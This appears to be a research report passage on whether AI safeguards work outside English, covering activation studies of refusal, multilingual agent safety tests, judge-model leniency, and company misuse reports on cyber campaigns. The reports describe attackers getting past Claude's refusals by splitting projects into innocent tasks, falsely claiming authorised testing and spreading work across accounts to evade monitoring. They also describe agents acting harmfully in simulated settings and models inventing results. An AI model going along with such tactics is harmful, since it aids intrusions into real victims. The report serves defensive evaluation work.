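A score can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without measuring harm. Aziz and colleagues took their harmful prompts from collections of dangerous requests and their harmless ones from a set of everyday instructions. These sources differ in topic and style as well as in harm. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, found that prompt length alone could partly separate such sets, scoring 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

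Balani and Panda trained a classifier on a model's activations in English and tested it in nine other languages. When harmful and harmless prompts were easy to tell apart, it scored at least 0.97 in every language on Qwen 2.5. They also tested it on XSTest, a set of prompts in which the harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, deliberately resemble harmful ones. The average score fell by 0.017 in three high-resource languages and 0.042 in three medium-resource ones, but by 0.276 in three low-resource languages, to about 0.71. A second model showed nearly the same pattern.

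Bad translation could produce this result, particularly where a harmless prompt depends on a double meaning. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Three languages with almost identical translation quality had falls of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.21, so quality as they measured it does not explain the pattern. But their measure counts matching strings of letters, so it could miss a lost double meaning. Another possible cause is that models split words into more fragments in some languages. When Balani and Panda controlled for both factors, the effect of a language's resource level was no longer statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only nine languages.

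These results weaken the claim that models still fully recognise harm in low-resource languages. They do not show that the repair fails, since a weak signal can still improve refusals, as Balani and Panda acknowledge. They matter especially for cyber misuse because many cyber requests are dual-use. A model could recognise an openly malicious request in a low-resource language and still misjudge a legitimate one that resembles it.

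### Is refusal shared across languages?

If models handle refusal the same way in every language, developers could strengthen it in English and expect other languages to benefit. In 2025, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported that a refusal direction taken from one language controlled refusals almost perfectly in others, if the model already refused reliably in the first language. The direction worked less well in the only clearly low-resource language of the 14 they tested.

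Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 in three more languages. Without any intervention, the model complied with 25% of harmful requests in one language, and with 88% and 92% in the other two. Strengthening the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1% in the first language, but only to 41% and 43% in the other two.

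The refusal direction from the better-protected language worked well in most of the others, but directions from the two poorly protected languages had no reliable effect in any language, including the ones they came from. In those two languages, the model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts also overlapped heavily. Ivanova concludes that languages share a refusal direction to varying degrees, depending on how well the model already refuses in the source language.

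Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, go further and reject the idea of a universal representation of harm, at least for the four African languages they studied. They measured how much of the English gap between harmful and harmless prompts each language retains. In the invented example above, the gap is 7 points in English and 4 in the other language, so the other language retains 57%. Across three models and four languages, the figure was below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. Rewriting the prompts with local idioms and settings hardly changed the results, so literal translation does not seem to be the main problem. The findings fit Faruna's suggestion that harmful intent in a low-resource language does not map cleanly onto whatever triggers refusal in English.

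These results are hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues, who studied two of the same languages and two of the same model families. Oppong and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored slightly lower than harmless ones in half of the 12 cases, whereas Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts reliably scored higher. The methods differ in ways that could affect the results. Oppong and colleagues used a direction from English alone and based their main results on the same layer in every model, while Aziz and colleagues combined ten languages and chose a layer for each model. Ivanova found that the signal in poorly protected languages was strongest at a different depth than in English, so a study of only one layer may underestimate it.

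Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Ivanova and Oppong and colleagues both write of a refusal direction, but they calculate it from harmful and harmless prompts, just as Aziz and colleagues calculate the harmfulness direction. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, measured the two separately in Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and Indian languages. They used 100 harmful prompts, each with a closely matched harmless counterpart. They calculated a harm direction from the prompts, and a refusal direction by comparing the model's refusals with its other answers.

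In the middle layers, the harm direction was nearly the same in all six languages tested. Its similarity between English and the Indian languages was about 0.90 (1 means identical), although the signal was stronger in English. The change that accompanied a refusal came mostly in later layers and was almost unrelated to the harm direction. In the middle of the network, English and the Indian languages shared 43% of the parts most involved in handling harmful prompts, but they shared only 3% in the final layer.

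When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harm direction throughout each answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. A random push of the same size made it refuse about 13% of those harmful requests. This is good evidence of action failure in Sarvam-30B. The model recognises harm in much the same way in each language, but the later steps that produce a refusal are specific to the language.

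Sarvam-30B had an advantage because its training focused on these languages. The studies that found weak recognition mostly used general-purpose models in languages with much less text. Most likely, recognition comes with knowledge of a language, while refusal also needs safety training that reaches that language. A model that knows a language fairly well would then mostly show action failure, and one that barely knows it would show both recognition and action failure.

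### Which models the evidence covers

All the evidence from inside models comes from open ones, because outsiders cannot read a commercial model's activations. Aziz and colleagues, Balani and Panda, and Oppong and colleagues used models with seven to nine billion parameters, and Ivanova used a single model with 14 billion. Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of their analysis on a second model with 30 billion parameters and found a similar split between the middle and final layers, but they did not test whether strengthening the harm direction restores refusals in that model.

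The leading commercial models showed almost no language gap on MultiJail, so they may not share these faults, or their developers may have trained them out. Developers can check by reading their own models' activations. If harmful prompts in a language separate cleanly from similar harmless ones, recalibrating the refusal threshold is an easy repair to try first. If they don't, no threshold will work, and the model needs more training in that language.

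## What has been tested on agents and cyber tasks outside English, and how far can the results be trusted?

Most of the tests described so far put one request at a time to a chat model, and few of the requests concerned cyber attacks. Government AI institutes have run two exercises that come closer to cyber misuse by agents. The first tested how well a model performed cyber tasks in English and Korean, but the institutes published no results by language. The second tested agents in nine languages, but only on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It also showed that models are unreliable judges of what agents do, which matters because many safeguards are models.

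### Willingness and ability

A model may be useless to an attacker because it refuses or because it can't do the task. As the Somali test showed, both its refusals and its skills can be weaker in a language with little training text. Weaker refusals increase the risk of misuse, while weaker skills reduce it.

To measure a model's ability, testers have to prevent refusals from affecting the results. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with closed American models on cyber tasks in 2026, it ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off.

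Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how safeguards can distort a test of a model's ability. The two are the same model, but Fable 5.1, the public version, has stricter safeguards. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model usually answers instead. The classifiers fired consistently in Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like the older model. Anthropic therefore measured ability on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off.

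A test of whether a model is willing to help with cyber misuse must keep the safeguards on and use requests the model should refuse. A good result on a test of ability doesn't show how the model would do on a test of willingness, or the reverse.

### The cyber tests of February 2025

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a two-part exercise. One part was the chat test in ten languages that Vij and colleagues later reported in full. The other, led by the UK, tested whether a model's cyber abilities changed when its instructions were not in English.

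The UK used Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" tasks, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text. These tasks are openly exercises, so a model is unlikely to refuse them. Mistral Large, one of the two models in the chat test, attempted each task ten times in English and ten times in Korean. The UK also ran 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark ten times each. Japan used Cybench to compare Japanese with English.

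The network's statement does not report what it found about language, and it gives no success rate for either benchmark in any language. The network concluded that human reviewers catch errors in automated grading, that graders need clearer criteria, and that shared software saves time. A summary by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, lists Cybench among the benchmarks, but the results it gives concern translation and grading. The network does not seem to have published the cyber results since.

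Even with the figures, the comparison might have been inconclusive. In the later exercise, two open-weight models succeeded in only about 8% and 10% of their attempts at Cybench. If Mistral Large did about as well, nearly all its successes came from a handful of tasks, and any difference between languages would depend on those tasks. Attempting each task ten times makes the estimate for that task more precise but doesn't increase the number of tasks.

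### Agents in nine languages

The network's next exercise tested two agents, one using a larger closed model and the other a smaller open-weight model, in English and eight other languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results without naming the models. The network had already published a summary, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, in July 2025, so both models are now old.

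Each agent received 156 tasks in each language, 77 on fraud and 79 on leaks of sensitive information. The agents could use simulated tools, such as email or a file reader. The tasks were of three types, each with its own definition of a pass.

| Type of task | Tasks per language | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | 93 | The agent refuses outright |
| The user's request is harmless, but something the agent reads contains a malicious instruction | 38 | The agent does not follow the malicious instruction and does not refuse the user's request |
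| The user's request is harmless but ambiguous, or risky if the agent is careless | 25 | The agent completes the task safely or asks for clarification |

The larger agent's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% across languages, with a mean of 46%. The smaller agent's ranged from about 14% to 35%, with a mean of 23%. Averaged over both agents, the pass rate in English was about 40%, slightly higher than in the other languages. The larger agent accounted for this advantage, and English was behind in some combinations of agent and task.

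These rates look much worse than those in the chat exercise, where 85.1% and 73.7% of answers were acceptable. Seah and colleagues think the drop may indicate that safety is harder to achieve in agents, which is plausible, but the two sets of figures are not comparable. The exercises used different models, topics, numbers of prompts and definitions of success. In the agent exercise, an agent could fail a harmless task simply by using a tool incorrectly, which happened in about 30% of harmless tasks in English.

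The overall pass rate is hard to interpret even on its own. An agent that refused every task would be useless, but it would have passed all 93 malicious tasks and failed the rest, scoring 60%, which is higher than the best overall rate in the exercise.

Several of the institutes' language annexes report separate results for malicious tasks, which matter most for misuse. The larger agent refused 49% of these tasks in English and 22% to 44% in the six other languages with figures. The smaller agent refused 33% in English, more in French, and 13% to 31% in the other five languages. English therefore had the higher refusal rate in 11 of 12 comparisons, a more consistent advantage than in the overall rates.

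The evidence is still weak. Each agent's results in other languages are all compared with the same single English run, so one unusually good run would skew every comparison. Different teams also graded different languages, and some of the score differences between languages amount to only a few tasks.

The Korean team compared grades for the same tasks in English and Korean. In 50 cases the agent passed in English and failed in Korean, and in nine it did the reverse, a difference too large to be chance. This seems to conflict with *ROK-FORTRESS*, in which models' answers were on average less harmful in Korean, but that study scored what models wrote rather than what agents did. The Korean team also noticed that agents often went ahead with a task in Korean where they would have asked a question in English. That would make them fail more often in Korean even if they recognised harm equally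 well in both languages.

### Failures of ability that look like safety

The Canadian team, which graded Farsi and Telugu, found that agents often started a harmful task but could not finish it. On fraud tasks, the larger agent partly carried out the harmful activity in 36% of cases in Telugu and 14% in English. For the smaller agent, the figures were 22% and 6%. Partial and complete execution both counted as failures, so the pass rate does not distinguish between them.

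In Farsi, the agents did better than in English at resisting malicious instructions hidden in what they read. They also failed far more often to run tools in Farsi, and the Canadian team believes they were simply worse at following the hidden instructions, rather than more alert to the danger. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

Agents also sometimes passed by accident, treating a hidden instruction as ordinary text to copy without recognising the attack. The simulated tools may have caused some failures too. In a few cases, an agent noted that the setting was simulated and carried out the harmful task while warning against doing it for real. It might have refused in a real system.

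Translation also introduced faults. The institutes had to translate both the tasks and the tools, and a tool could fail if a name was translated in one but not the other. Agents sometimes converted a name back into English letters, so it no longer matched the name in the tool.

### The cybersecurity part did not vary language

The exercise's cybersecurity part did not compare languages. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two other open-weight models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier tasks. They varied the randomness of the models' output, the number of attempts, how much text a model could use, the instructions and the available tools. The tasks tested ability, so the results don't measure refusals in any language.

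A small fault can easily distort a cyber test. In one Intercode task, the instructions gave the wrong ending for a file name, and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Translating the tasks could introduce more such errors, so someone would need to check that every task is still solvable in every language.

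### Can models judge behaviour in other languages?

In both exercises, the institutes had models grade the results and compared those grades with the grades of human annotators who knew the language. In the chat exercise, Vij and colleagues found that the model's grades differed from the human grades on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with a maximum of 18.9% in one language.

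Disagreement was higher in the agent exercise, where each judge had to assess a whole record of actions. It ranged from 15% to 36% across languages for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other, which officially supports only English. The averages were about 23% and 28%, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*.

Even in English, the better judge disagreed with humans on 12% of fraud tasks and 20% of leak tasks, so language does not account for all of the disagreement. The amount of training text does not fully explain the pattern either, because the highest disagreement in the chat exercise was in a language with plenty of text.

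The judges were usually too lenient. In the chat exercise, the most common problem was that the judge accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful content. In the agent exercise, the judges sometimes mistook malicious tasks for harmless ones. They also passed agents that had started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. There were exceptions, including Mandarin Chinese, where both judges were stricter than the human annotators.

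A judge that makes different errors in different languages can exaggerate or hide a language gap. The effect can be large, as in the Japanese team's figures for the smaller agent on malicious tasks.

| Who graded | Pass rate in English | Pass rate in Japanese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 33% | 27% | 6 points |
| Model judge | 53% | 33% | 19 points |

The judge was too lenient in both languages but much more so in English, which tripled English's apparent advantage. The gaps in other studies that used automated graders could be too large or too small, unless people who know the languages have checked a good sample of the grades.

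Human grades are not perfect either. The Japanese team reports a pass rate of 28% and the Australian team 12% for what appear to be the same English results from the smaller agent on the 25 ambiguous or risky tasks. That is a difference of only four tasks. Seah and colleagues note that annotators disagreed about what counted as harm and when a case was impossible to judge.

### What this means for safeguards

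A classifier or monitor built on a language model does much the same job as these judges. If it is too lenient in some language, misuse in that language gets through.

A judge's disagreement rate with humans can greatly understate how many harmful answers it misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the judge differs from humans only in accepting 50 of the harmful ones. The disagreement rate is just 5%, but the judge has missed half of the harmful answers. Developers therefore need to know what share of harmful cases a safeguard misses in each language, as well as how often it is right overall.

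If a developer uses similar models to block misuse and to test the blocking, both may miss the same cases. The test would then overstate how well the safeguard works.

In Farsi, the two judges disagreed with humans on 23% and 18% of tasks from malicious users, but on 44% and 54% of harmless tasks that needed care. Cyber requests may be especially hard to judge, because judging dual-use requests also depends on context.

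Specialised classifiers may do better than general-purpose judges. The Canadian team tested Granite Guardian, a two-billion-parameter safety classifier, on the Farsi and Telugu prompts. It flagged at least 99% of the fraud prompts and 96.5% of the leak prompts in each language, including many that the agents had failed to refuse. But the team does not report a false alarm rate, and in 50 of the 79 leak tasks the user's own request was harmless. If the team included those prompts, the classifier would have blocked many legitimate users.

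OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a multilingual check of models that classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI tested them on a general knowledge exam that professionals had translated into 14 languages, and they did as well as the models they were built from. This suggests that the extra training did not damage their command of those languages. The exam did not test whether they recognise harmful requests in those languages, so it is not enough to show that they work as classifiers in them.

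### What developers publish

Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, the same seven as in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. It gives one harmless response rate for all the languages together. For Claude Fable 5.1, this rate was 94.67% without added instructions and 99.53% in Anthropic's chat product. The model refused no harmless requests in the first setting and 0.34% in the second.

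A combined rate can hide a low rate in one language. If each language had the same number of prompts, a rate of 97% in six languages and 81% in the seventh would average about 94.7%. There is no sign that this happened, and Anthropic attributes most of the drop from its previous model's rate to requests about illegal drugs. But the combined rate can't rule out such a gap between languages, and it doesn't show how many of the requests, if any, concerned cyber misuse.

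Anthropic reports its tests of cyber classifiers separately. In one of these tests, Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples, but Anthropic combines every category of cyber harm in that result and does not break it down by language.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also gives a single figure, a 91.5% refusal rate for Astra in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's multilingual figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro, described earlier, is not split by language either.

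These figures show that developers test cyber safeguards and test in several languages, but none of them measures how often a model refuses cyber requests in a particular language. They therefore don't show whether the cyber safeguards work as well outside English.

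## What do misuse reports show about harmful projects split into ordinary requests?

AI companies sometimes publish reports on the attackers they have banned. Several of these attackers got help with a harmful project by asking for it in pieces. The reports are good evidence that this happens, but they cannot show how often, and they leave a lot of doubt about how much the splitting helped.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

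In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by GTG-1002, its name for a group that it has high confidence is sponsored by the Chinese state. That November it published a full report and a shorter summary, both titled *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software, against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

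The group used the model to carry out the attacks as well as to give advice. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. According to Anthropic's summary, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, at perhaps four to six points in each attack. In two examples from the full report, the model worked for up to four hours in one and up to six in the other, and the human operator spent at most 20 minutes on each.

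The estimate appears to leave out building the software that directed the model. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built this software and that it was the hardest part of the system.

### Splitting and deception

According to Anthropic's summary, the attackers got around Claude's refusal training in two ways. They divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent, without giving the model the full context, and they told it that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive testing.

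Anthropic's accounts differ on whether the role-play or the splitting of tasks mattered more. Its full report calls the role-play "the key", but elsewhere emphasises that each task appeared legitimate in isolation. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, described the campaign to Congress in December 2025. In his written testimony, in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he says that the attackers used the false claim "in some instances", and that they spread the work over many accounts, each using separate copies of the model for parts of the attacks. This is a third factor, because a monitor that followed one account would have missed most of the project even if it read every message.

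To measure the effect of each factor, Anthropic would have to compare requests that differ only in that factor. For example, it could test the divided tasks with and without the false claim, and test the same claim with an undivided request. It has not published such a comparison or said how many requests the model refused.

The false claim and the splitting of the plan may also have depended on each other. Searching a system for weaknesses is legitimate if the owner has agreed to it, so some tasks may have looked innocent only because of the false claim. The claim would have been harder to believe if the model had received the whole plan at once. If neither would have worked alone, their separate contributions can't be measured.

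Claiming authorisation does not always get a model to help. The older models that Campbell and colleagues tested refused more often when students truthfully said they were authorised.

Missing context cannot fully explain Claude's compliance either. According to the full report, Claude kept track of operations over several days, sorted stolen data by its value to spies and documented every phase of the attack, so at least some copies of the model must have had substantial context. Either they accepted the false claim despite signs it was untrue, or their refusal training failed on fairly clearly harmful requests.

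Developers need to know which factor mattered because the remedies differ. They can train a model to give less weight to claims it cannot check, but that would not help with a project whose parts are acceptable without any claim.

### How Anthropic found and answered the campaign

Anthropic's full report attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the attack. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that one of several automated systems triggered an immediate human investigation. These systems include classifiers for cyber misuse and rules that match known patterns. Anthropic detected the attack within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, too late to prevent the successful intrusions.

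Anthropic has not identified the system that detected GTG-1002 or what set it off, so the detection does not show that a monitor caught what checks on single requests had missed. A check on single requests can also catch a long campaign, because it gets so many chances. Suppose it flags one in 1,000 of an attacker's requests, at random. The chance that it flags at least one is 95% after 3,000 requests, but only about 5% after 50. GTG-1002 made thousands of requests at its peak, so its detection is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would have noticed a smaller project.

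The model's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented results, including login details that did not work, so people had to check its results before acting on them. Anthropic calls these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but they are a weakness of the model rather than a safeguard, and better models will presumably make fewer of them.

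Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks early and to investigate operations spread over many accounts. Most of these measures concern monitoring rather than refusal training.

A later analysis by Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, helps explain why. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, counted the attack techniques each attacker used, and gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers and fewer than several low-risk ones. Overall, the number of techniques was only weakly correlated with risk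 (0.27).

Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because its software chained the techniques together into a largely automatic operation. This gives limited support to the idea that the danger lay in the combination. They compared GTG-1002 with other attackers, not with legitimate users, so they do not show that the individual techniques looked innocent. The risk score also includes Anthropic's own assessment of the harm and of the model's contribution, so it is not an independent measure.

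### What outsiders could check

Several security researchers disputed the GTG-1002 report, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as web addresses or file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for on their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and described techniques that existing tools already detect. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others.

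The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collects similar complaints. It contrasts the report with one that the security company Volexity published a month earlier, which did include indicators for a different group that appeared to use AI. Some critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence.

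The lack of public indicators makes it hard to confirm who was behind the campaign. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used public database of attack methods, attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" group. The entry relies on Anthropic's account, so it does not independently confirm this attribution.

Indicators, the traces an attack leaves on a victim's network, can help show that it took place, but they would have revealed very little about how the attackers split up tasks because they do not include the attackers' conversations with the model. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for evidence that would be more useful here, including prompts, failures and how often people had to intervene. Anthropic has the conversations, but publishing them in full could teach other attackers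 how to get past its safeguards.

Another objection was that agents could not yet do this kind of work. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* cites researchers who had found that agents needed human input to complete tasks with many steps. Later cases have made this objection much weaker. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes a similar setup in an intrusion into Mexican government agencies, for which researchers recovered the attacker's own records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. These cases make Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 more plausible but do not confirm its details.

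### Two cases from OpenAI

A month before Anthropic's report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described less automated attempts at misuse. It explains that a meaningful share of the activity OpenAI investigates falls into a "gray zone" of dual-use requests. In two of its cases, operators pursued harmful software projects largely through such requests. OpenAI also published each case separately under the title *Cyber Operation* (2025).

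In the first case, a Russian-speaking operator used several accounts to try to develop malicious software. The accounts appeared to belong to criminal groups. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious content, so the operator mostly asked for component code. OpenAI does not consider this code inherently malicious, but thinks the operator probably assembled it into something harmful elsewhere. The operator kept returning to the same code in different conversations, which suggested ongoing development rather than a few experiments.

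This case is a clearer example of the decomposition gap than GTG-1002. The model recognised and refused the openly harmful requests, but the operator still got usable code. OpenAI mentions no false claim of authorisation, although it does not rule one out.

Some requests may have been less innocent than this description implies. OpenAI says part of the code was probably meant to help software avoid detection. A stricter model might have refused that part without seeing any other request, but it would also have refused more requests from legitimate security researchers.

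In the second case, OpenAI banned a group of accounts whose operators wrote mainly in Korean. Each account appeared to have one narrow purpose, and many were active during the same short periods. According to OpenAI, many of the requests were dual-use. Others were more suspicious, such as requests to draft phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or other information.

OpenAI does not say why the Korean-language operators divided the work. They may not have done it to evade safeguards, since software teams routinely give each member a separate job. Either way, someone who reviewed a single account could have seen a developer working on one fairly ordinary project.

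Check Point Research, an outside source, reports that attackers also deliberately and systematically break tasks into smaller requests that appear less risky. It does not estimate how many attackers do this or how often it succeeds.

OpenAI says that it looks for patterns in attackers' behaviour rather than at isolated interactions, but it does not explain how it first noticed either group. It used evidence from outside the conversations to connect the accounts with known attackers. The Russian-speaking operators had posted about their activities in a Telegram channel for criminals. The Korean-language activity overlapped with attacks on diplomatic missions in South Korea that the security company Trellix had described. The overlap was consistent with North Korean involvement, but OpenAI could not independently establish that involvement.

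### How much the attackers gained

OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave either group a new capability. But Anthropic described large gains in speed and scale, and Graham testified that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator.

| | GTG-1002 | Russian-speaking case | Korean-language case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Carried out most of the operation | Wrote and corrected code | Wrote and corrected code, drafted messages |
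| New capability, in the company's judgement | No fundamentally new techniques | No evidence of any | No evidence of any |
| Estimated gain in speed or scale | Work of a ten-person team | None given | None given |
| Harm that the company confirmed | A handful of intrusions | None | None |

The two companies do not really contradict each other. Graham also testified that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques, so GTG-1002 might have passed OpenAI's test too.

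Novelty is a poor test for a project made of ordinary parts, because people can usually find such parts elsewhere. The attacker saves time in producing the parts and fitting them together, and a finding of no novel capability does not show how much. OpenAI also could not see what the operators did with the code outside its service. It did observe attackers in many kinds of operation adding AI to their existing workflows, in some cases to make them more efficient.

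Anthropic's estimate also needs caution. Graham called it preliminary, and Anthropic has not explained how it was calculated or whether it includes the time people spent building the software and checking invented results. Easterly pointed out that outsiders cannot tell which tasks AI sped up and which ones standard tools could have done anyway. The 80–90% figure does not resolve this, because it measures the share of the work the model did, not the time it saved. Anthropic's summary also overstated the attack's speed at first, giving a rate of thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

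Despite these doubts, GTG-1002 probably gained more than the other two groups. OpenAI's users still had to assemble and run the code themselves, while GTG-1002's software and the model did most of that work. If GTG-1002 did gain more, the difference came more from using an agent than from splitting the project into parts.

Both companies were also reporting on their own products. They chose what to measure and publish, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Anthropic's critics suspect it of exaggerating the danger, and one could equally suspect OpenAI of playing it down. Neither suspicion is evidence that a particular figure is wrong, and Anthropic also made the embarrassing admission in its report that attackers had successfully misused its model.

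### Cases that companies do not see or report

Published cases are a biased sample of split-up projects, because a company can only report attackers it has noticed. An attacker who divides a project well enough to pass as an ordinary user may never appear in a report. The reports therefore probably overrepresent attackers who worked on a large scale, made mistakes or were already known to investigators.

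Check Point Research found that all the operations it reviewed came to light through attackers' mistakes or monitoring by AI companies, and none through the victims' own defences. It expects operations to remain hidden if attackers avoid such mistakes, use stolen accounts or run models on their own computers.

Attackers can also split their work between different companies' models. OpenAI reports that it increasingly finds attackers using several AI models. In one case, OpenAI used Anthropic's reporting to link an influence operation Anthropic had exposed to a group OpenAI had disrupted the year before. When attackers do this, each company may see only part of the project, however well it monitors its own users.

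Companies then choose which of the detected cases to publish. Guru and colleagues included only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to identify the techniques. The share of attackers they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second, but they say better detection may have contributed. OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks of all kinds by October 2025, but did not say how many had split a harmful project into ordinary requests. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that Anthropic's newest report gives no overall figures for misuse.

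Without such figures, nobody outside the companies can work out how common split-up projects are or what share of them the safeguards stop. Public pressure could reduce even the evidence now available. Martin quotes David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, warning that companies will stop disclosing these cases unless governments or others encourage or require them to continue.

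## Have attackers gained anything by working in another language?

Reports of AI misuse often mention which language the attackers spoke or wrote in, but none of the well-documented cyber cases gives good evidence that it helped them get past a safeguard. In the most detailed case, a series of intrusions into Mexican government agencies, other explanations fit better. These cases can't rule out a language effect, though, because they involve languages with a good deal of available text, and companies may fail to notice misuse in the languages their safeguards handle worst.

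### An operator's language and a language effect

The attacker in the Mexican case wrote to Claude in Spanish, and some people concluded that this helped. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (2026) took the Spanish prompts as a sign that languages other than English can probably get round a model's safeguards. VPNCentral's *Hacker Jailbreaks Claude AI to Generate Exploits and Steal Mexican Government Data* credits "persistent Spanish prompts" with getting round Claude's safeguards, and attributes this claim to Gambit Security, the Israeli company that discovered the intrusions. Gambit's own February 2026 announcement does not mention language.

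People who speak Spanish usually write in Spanish, whether or not it weakens a safeguard. The choice of language helped an attacker only if the model would have been less willing to help with the same request in another language. A misuse case normally shows what happened in only one language, so there is nothing to compare it with.

Investigators mostly use language to work out who the attackers are. OpenAI labelled two of its October 2025 cases by the operators' language, Russian and Korean. In a third, OpenAI (2025) listed the use of Chinese and the targeting of Taiwan's semiconductor industry among the signs that the operators were serving Chinese intelligence. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used Spanish words in attackers' web addresses as clues to their targets in Mexico.

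An attacker described as "Russian-speaking" may not have written the prompts in Russian, since a Russian speaker can write to a model in English. Nationality is an even weaker clue to the language used. According to FIR Risk's *Same AI, Different Mission*, Google found that state-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia misused its Gemini models in late 2025, but this finding does not show what language they used.

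### The intrusions into Mexican government agencies

Gambit Security's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026) describes how attackers used AI to break into Mexico's federal tax authority and at least eight other government organisations. A Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal (2026) reports that the attackers stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

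Check Point Research says the campaign ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. It counts 1,088 prompts in 34 sessions, which led Claude to execute 5,317 commands. The attacker also used an OpenAI model to analyse data from the victims' servers.

Accounts differ on the number of victims and attackers. Bloomberg names eight victims, and SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026) lists the same eight plus Mexico City's health department. Paganini's *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (2026) reports ten agencies and a financial institution. Gambit attributes the attack to a small group, while Check Point Research describes a single operator.

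Some of the alleged victims deny that they were breached. The national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state government of Jalisco said the attack had affected only federal networks. The tax authority had not commented when Bloomberg published its article, but SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation* reports that it also dismissed the claim.

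Gambit had a commercial reason to publicize the case, since it published the findings alongside an announcement of $61 million in funding. Other companies have confirmed parts of its account. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, covers the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility and is based on more than 350 files. Dragos found a significant compromise of the utility's office network and a failed attempt to reach its industrial systems. This check was not fully independent, because Gambit had recovered the files and asked Dragos for help.

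The denials are about the breaches, not the attacker's conversations with Claude, which are more relevant to the question of language. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved. A representative told Bloomberg that the attacker eventually got past Claude's safeguards.

### Why the early objections point away from Spanish

Claude objected at first and warned the attacker about malicious intent. The attacker presented the work as authorised security testing, and Claude eventually complied. Gambit says getting past the objections took about 40 minutes. Anthropic says Claude still occasionally refused requests after that.

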